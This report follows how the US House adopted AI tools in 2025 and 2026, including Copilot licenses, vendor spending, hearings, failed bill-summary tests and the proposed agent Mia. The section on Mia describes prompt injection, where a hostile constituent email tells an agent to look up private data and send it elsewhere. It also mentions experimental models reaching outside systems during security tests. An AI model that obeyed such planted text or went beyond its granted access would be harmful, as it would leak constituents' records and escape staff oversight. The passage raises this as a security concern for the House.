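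The committee was also assessing the results of its own oversight, and most of the areas it assessed concern whether a process exists, which is a fairly low bar. In mid-2024 the House AI Center had no dedicated staff or money. That autumn the Capitol Police were still reviewing their AI policy, and the Publishing Office was still setting up its lab. The Library had more than a dozen uses in its inventory, but many of its experiments had not produced results good enough to put into practice. It was confident in only a handful, including detecting security threats and turning scanned pages into text. The committee twice pressed the Library's Congressional Research Service to prioritize using AI for bill summaries.

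In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that both chambers' AI rules were poorly understood and seldom enforced. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. The report relied on anonymous and on-the-record interviews with a few dozen people, not a survey, but it covers staff awareness and enforcement, which the status tables leave out.

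### Questions for the next Congress

The committee ended its final report with 19 questions for its successors in the 119th Congress. Several were about keeping up with the executive branch, because House staff would find it harder to oversee agencies that had much better technology. The committee asked how much money the legislative branch should aim to spend on AI, how soon member offices could have a secure place to experiment, and how to turn small pilots into tools for the whole institution. It also asked whether government or industry should train staff, how offices could share data and software more easily, and how to measure whether an AI system was succeeding and change direction if it wasn't.

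## Giving AI tools to House staff, 2025 to 2026

When the 119th Congress began in January 2025, the House had an AI policy, but an office that wanted a chatbot generally had to buy its own. The rules the House adopted that month direct the House Administration Committee, the CAO and other administrative offices to "continue efforts to integrate artificial intelligence technologies" into the chamber's work, according to the news site NOTUS. A committee aide told NOTUS that the wording was meant to be flexible because the technology keeps changing. The provision left the choice of tools to the committee and the officers but gave them the backing of the whole House.

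The subcommittee also got its new name, Modernization and Innovation, at the start of this Congress. Its jurisdiction now includes the "evaluation and advancement of new and emerging innovations" as well as its older work of overseeing modernization projects. Bice explained the change at a December 2025 hearing, published as the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). Bice said that work to close the Select Committee's recommendations would continue, but that the House also had to stop its systems from "getting stuck in time." The subcommittee had been adding projects of its own since 2023, so the new wording mostly confirmed what it already did. Norma Torres of California had succeeded Kilmer as ranking member, and the other three members stayed.

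### Copilot

Bice's main example of innovation was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. In March 2024, Axios reported that the CAO's cybersecurity office had barred House staff from using Copilot because it might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. In early 2025, the House was still considering whether to approve it. Speaker Mike Johnson announced the end of the ban that September at the Congressional Hackathon, an event for people who build software for Congress.

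The subcommittee and the CAO then spent a couple of months planning licenses and training. By December 17, 2025, 150 member offices, about a third of the total, had licenses. Bice said licenses would be available to every member, committee, leadership and support office from January 2026. The 2023 ChatGPT trial had also reached about 150 offices, so the January expansion was the larger change.

Bice called Copilot a "game-changing first step" but gave no figures on how often staff used it or what it did for them, and the number of licenses does not measure either.

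Spending records give some idea of which other tools offices chose. CNBC reviewed House records for the year ending March 31, 2026, and found $113,740 in payments to named AI vendors, according to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?* ChatGPT accounted for $100,580 and Anthropic's Claude for $13,160. Democratic members' offices spent $54,165 and Republican members' offices spent $15,782. Committees and institutional accounts presumably spent the rest.

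These are small sums for more than 400 offices. They leave out free accounts and any AI tool that comes with a larger software contract, so they can't show whether staff use ChatGPT more than Copilot. Some uses were fairly ambitious. Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, told CNBC that her staff had used ChatGPT to build a searchable database of bills she had worked on and of material from constituents and outside groups.

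### What constituents want from AI

The December 2025 hearing was about how members communicate with the people they represent. Michael Neblo, a professor at Ohio State University, presented a survey of 1,000 citizens that his institute had run with the committee and the House Digital Service. Only 13 percent trusted Congress to do what is right, and at most one in five had contacted their member in the past year. Eighty percent said AI chatbots were not acceptable for matters of substance, making chatbots less acceptable than mass emails and social media.

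Neblo thought AI could help staff with routine requests, but said it would not "dent the core problem" unless offices used the time it saved well. He wanted them to spend it on online town halls to which a member invites a random sample of constituents. He reported that 94 percent of participants in his institute's events found them very valuable for democracy, and compared this with the 13 percent of people in a general survey who trusted Congress. The comparison is weak because the participants had chosen to attend and the survey asked a different question. The finding about chatbots doesn't depend on this comparison, and is a good reason for members to be careful about letting software answer constituents directly.

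Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, described two uses of AI that keep a person involved. One is in Brazil's Senate, which invites the public to submit questions for committee hearings and received 69,000 across 440 hearings in 2024. Staff there now use AI to remove duplicates, group similar questions and pick out those relevant to the committee's work. Noveck suggested that the House try this at a few hearings. The trial would be fairly low-risk because it would involve public comments and need no connection to House systems.

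The other example was a lookup tool for staff who answer the phone. In New Jersey, callers reach a person who uses AI to search a fixed set of documents. Noveck said the time needed to answer a call had fallen from 40 minutes to 3, although the state had also modernized its call centers in other ways. Bice asked how such a tool could reflect members' different positions. Noveck replied that developers could load it with one member's statements and bills and restrict its answers to those. This makes invented answers less likely, but the tool could still misread a document, so it matters that an aide sees the answer before the caller does.

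Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation was more concerned about how slowly the House approves new tools. She told the subcommittee that a one-year authorization process is incompatible with a two-year election cycle. A new member who asked for a tool on the first day could wait half a term for it. Wilson said other legislatures had moved faster by sorting tools by risk and reviewing the safer ones more quickly. Ken Ward, who leads the House Digital Service, said the CAO and committee staff were already reviewing the approval policy for cloud services. Bice had also asked whether vendors can find out why the House rejected them, but Ward did not answer that directly.

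### A data store for each member

Ward's own proposal concerned the software that offices use to manage constituents' letters, emails and cases. For about two decades, members have had only three or four vendors to choose from. Each office's data sits inside its vendor's system, where other companies can't reach it, so an office may not be able to use one company's mail system with another company's tool for sorting messages. Ward had founded one of the vendors, Fireside 21, and run it for ten years.

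Under the proposal, each member would have a separate House-hosted store of constituent data, which Ward called a "data lake." The member would decide which House or commercial applications could connect to it. An office could then add a new service without moving all its records to another vendor. In Ward's example, an invitation to cosponsor a bill would arrive with data on which constituents supported or opposed it.

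Torres asked how an intern answering the phone could tell a caller the status of a case without seeing the caller's Social Security number. Ward said the store could have different access rules for different parts of the data, although the vendors' software would have to work with those rules. Constituents might also be able to log in and check on a case themselves, after proving who they were. Ward added that the CAO was not proposing to put all this data into a large language model.

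These safeguards are sensible, but the current system protects data partly by keeping it with a few companies. If members authorize many more, data could leak from any of them, and the House will have to check them all. That would add work to an approval process Wilson already considered too slow.

The subcommittee had requested money for the project on November 20, 2025, about four weeks before it discussed the idea in public. It announced the approval on April 17, 2026, in the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation's Request for Constituent Engagement Innovation Project Funding was Approved* (2026). The money came from the Modernization Initiatives Account. Ward had said the full move would need several years of investment, with new features along the way. In July, Bice still described the project as not yet under way.

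### Bill summaries that failed the test

The full committee, not the subcommittee, took up AI at the Congressional Research Service on June 25, 2026. The Service writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov, the public website for legislation. The twelve analysts who write them can't keep up, so thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. Karen Donfried, the Service's director, told the committee that it had tested AI on about 1,000 bills. Staff reviewed 3,000 of the resulting summaries and found that only 3 percent met the Service's standards for publication.

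*Mix and Match*, an issue of the American Governance Institute's First Branch Forecast newsletter, questioned how much the Service's tests proved. The Service ran them between October 2023 and September 2024, using free versions of popular products. AI models have improved enormously since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they could do by the time of the hearing. A good summary also has to explain how a bill would change existing law, which is harder than condensing its text. The Service now plans to use AI for seven narrower steps in the work, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor, but says it needs new money in 2027 to get the full benefit.

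### Legislative data and the tools staff build

House staff have not waited for the Service. At the subcommittee's last hearing of the Congress, on public access to legislative data, Bice said that aides had built their own AI tools to summarize bills, find related ones and send alerts when the floor schedule changes. The hearing took place on July 21, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Schedule* (2026), although the committee's notice, *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation Hearing* (2026), had set it for July 1.

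Bice blamed the state of the official websites. The house.gov domain has more than 600 sites, and some carry different versions of the same data. Most have no real-time alerts, so an aide tracking bills has to keep refreshing the page, as Bice explained in the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee Chair Bice Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Modernizing Public Access*. Before the hearing, the American Governance Institute's letter *AGI Urges ModSub* (2026) made a similar complaint about scattered offices, inconsistent formats and unpredictable timing.

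AI has also strained Congress.gov. On June 16, traffic from AI bots grew until the site began to crash. The Library of Congress then required visitors to prove they were human, and 98 percent of the traffic disappeared. John Rutledge, the Library's deputy chief information officer, described the episode at the hearing, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*. The newsletter noted that much of this traffic comes from people building tools to make Congress easier to follow. If the Library shuts them out, AI systems may answer questions about bills from less reliable sources.

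One remedy is to give software direct access to congressional information. The Library of Congress already offers a data feed for programmers, and the Government Publishing Office announced in late 2025 that it was launching a server from which AI systems can retrieve its official documents. The Library is also redesigning Congress.gov and hopes to finish in 2027. Kirsten Gullickson of the Clerk's office, who coordinates the Congressional Data Task Force, told the subcommittee that nobody has the dedicated job of collecting good ideas from staff and passing them to developers.

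Daniel Schuman (2026) of the American Governance Institute told House appropriators that nearly eighty developers had taken part in a coding session at the latest Congressional Hackathon and produced seven prototypes. Sam Cook, a former intern, built a scheduling assistant called HillDesk. Akbar Khamidov, an intern at the House Digital Service, made a tool that transcribes and summarizes hearings, and said it had correctly counted votes on amendments in a recent test.

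### The AI Innovators Pipeline

On July 28, 2026, a week after the hearing, the subcommittee and the House AI Center launched the AI Innovators Pipeline, a program for staff who want to build such tools. Participants get access to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can develop and test software. Technical experts from the center mentor them, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026).

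The CAO set up the center on the committee's recommendation, and the subcommittee has since worked with the CAO to staff it. The sandbox partly settles the dispute over whether offices may test new technology themselves, because staff can experiment while the House keeps control of the environment.

First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans* welcomed the program as a way to use talent the House already has "while avoiding potential headaches." Maintaining the tools may be a harder problem later. Congressional aides and interns change jobs often, and someone will need to maintain the tools they wrote after they leave. Otherwise, a tool that an office relies on could stop working, or give wrong answers because a House website has changed.

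### Mia

That day, Bice also announced a formal request for money to develop a more ambitious project, an AI agent called My Intelligent Assistant, or Mia. An AI agent is software that can carry out a task in several steps and use other systems to do it. Mia would connect to data sources across the House, help staff find information and do essential tasks, and let offices add their own skills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026). Appropriators still had to approve the request. According to the same announcement, Bice had also secured funding for PRISM, a database to replace the Rules Committee's outdated system for handling amendments.

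An agent with access to House data raises security problems that an ordinary chatbot doesn't. An aide who pastes a public report into ChatGPT controls what the model receives, but an agent that searches an office's files might retrieve casework records or confidential drafts that the aide never meant to use. If the agent can also send messages or change records, its mistakes will take effect before anyone checks them.

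Outsiders might also be able to manipulate Mia. Language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in the text they read. Congressional offices receive huge amounts of mail from strangers, and a hostile email could contain instructions to look up private information and send it somewhere. The House would therefore have to decide whether Mia can see only what the aide using it may see, which actions need a person's approval, and who reviews the record of its actions. When the committee announced the request, it described Mia as "secure" but did not explain how it would handle any of this. The closest thing to a public answer is Ward's account of a different project, the constituent data store, with its separate permissions for different kinds of data.

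The Senate has been more cautious. Its staff may use ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Chat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but Senate policy prohibits tools that can independently access internal drives, email or Teams chats, according to Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*. A tool like Mia would probably break that rule. The drawback is that senators are debating how to regulate advanced systems that their own offices may not use, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*. But Gizmodo noted in its article on House spending that experimental models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An office assistant would work under very different conditions, but strict limits on what it can reach still seem wise.

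### The next set of recommendations

Despite all this activity, Torres told Roll Call in August 2026, "I think that we are all sort of scrambling," referring to the rest of the government as well as Congress. She said that finding the amendments to a bill was nearly impossible, even for people inside Congress.

Roll Call also reported another objection, that the focus on innovation could neglect the larger issues of congressional staffing levels and polarization. Testimony at the December hearing gives this some support. Noveck said that committee staffs were about 40 percent smaller than in 1980 and that Congress' support agencies had shrunk by 45 percent in a generation. AI might make up for some of that, but it can't replace experienced staff who know a subject and can negotiate over it. On polarization, Neblo said that a bipartisan online town hall with members of the Select Committee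 had greatly reduced participants' hostility toward the other party. But his institute measured this only two weeks afterward, so the effect may not have lasted.

Bice answered that practical improvements are worth making even if they attract little attention. She told Roll Call that they were not "a big beautiful reconciliation package," but they made the House work better. This is a fair defense of a four-member panel, which can get an alert system or a database built but can't do much about staffing or polarization unless appropriators and party leaders agree.

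The subcommittee spent August 2026 collecting ideas for a new set of bipartisan recommendations. Anyone from House staff to vendors and academics could submit one, but had to describe the problem, how to carry out the idea, and its likely cost and risks. The subcommittee ruled out proposals on campaigns, budget reform, and new coffee shops.

Outside groups sent in dozens of proposals. Adams (2026) reported in *Appetite for Modernization Stronger than Ever* that nine organizations, including the POPVOX Foundation and the Brennan Center for Justice, then wrote to the subcommittee with advice on how to use them. They wanted it to collect ideas more regularly and to group related projects before choosing any, so that new tools would work together and share infrastructure. The advice suits the AI projects especially well because Copilot, the constituent data stores, the staff-built tools and Mia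 may all need access to some of the same records, and settling the rules for that access once would be safer and cheaper.

The subcommittee intends the new recommendations to guide its work for several years, but after the November 2026 midterms, the next Congress's House Administration Committee must decide whether to keep the subcommittee. Both parties have reasons to keep it. Republicans created it and have already renewed it once, and Democrats Torres and Morelle publicly backed its largest new project, the constituent data stores.
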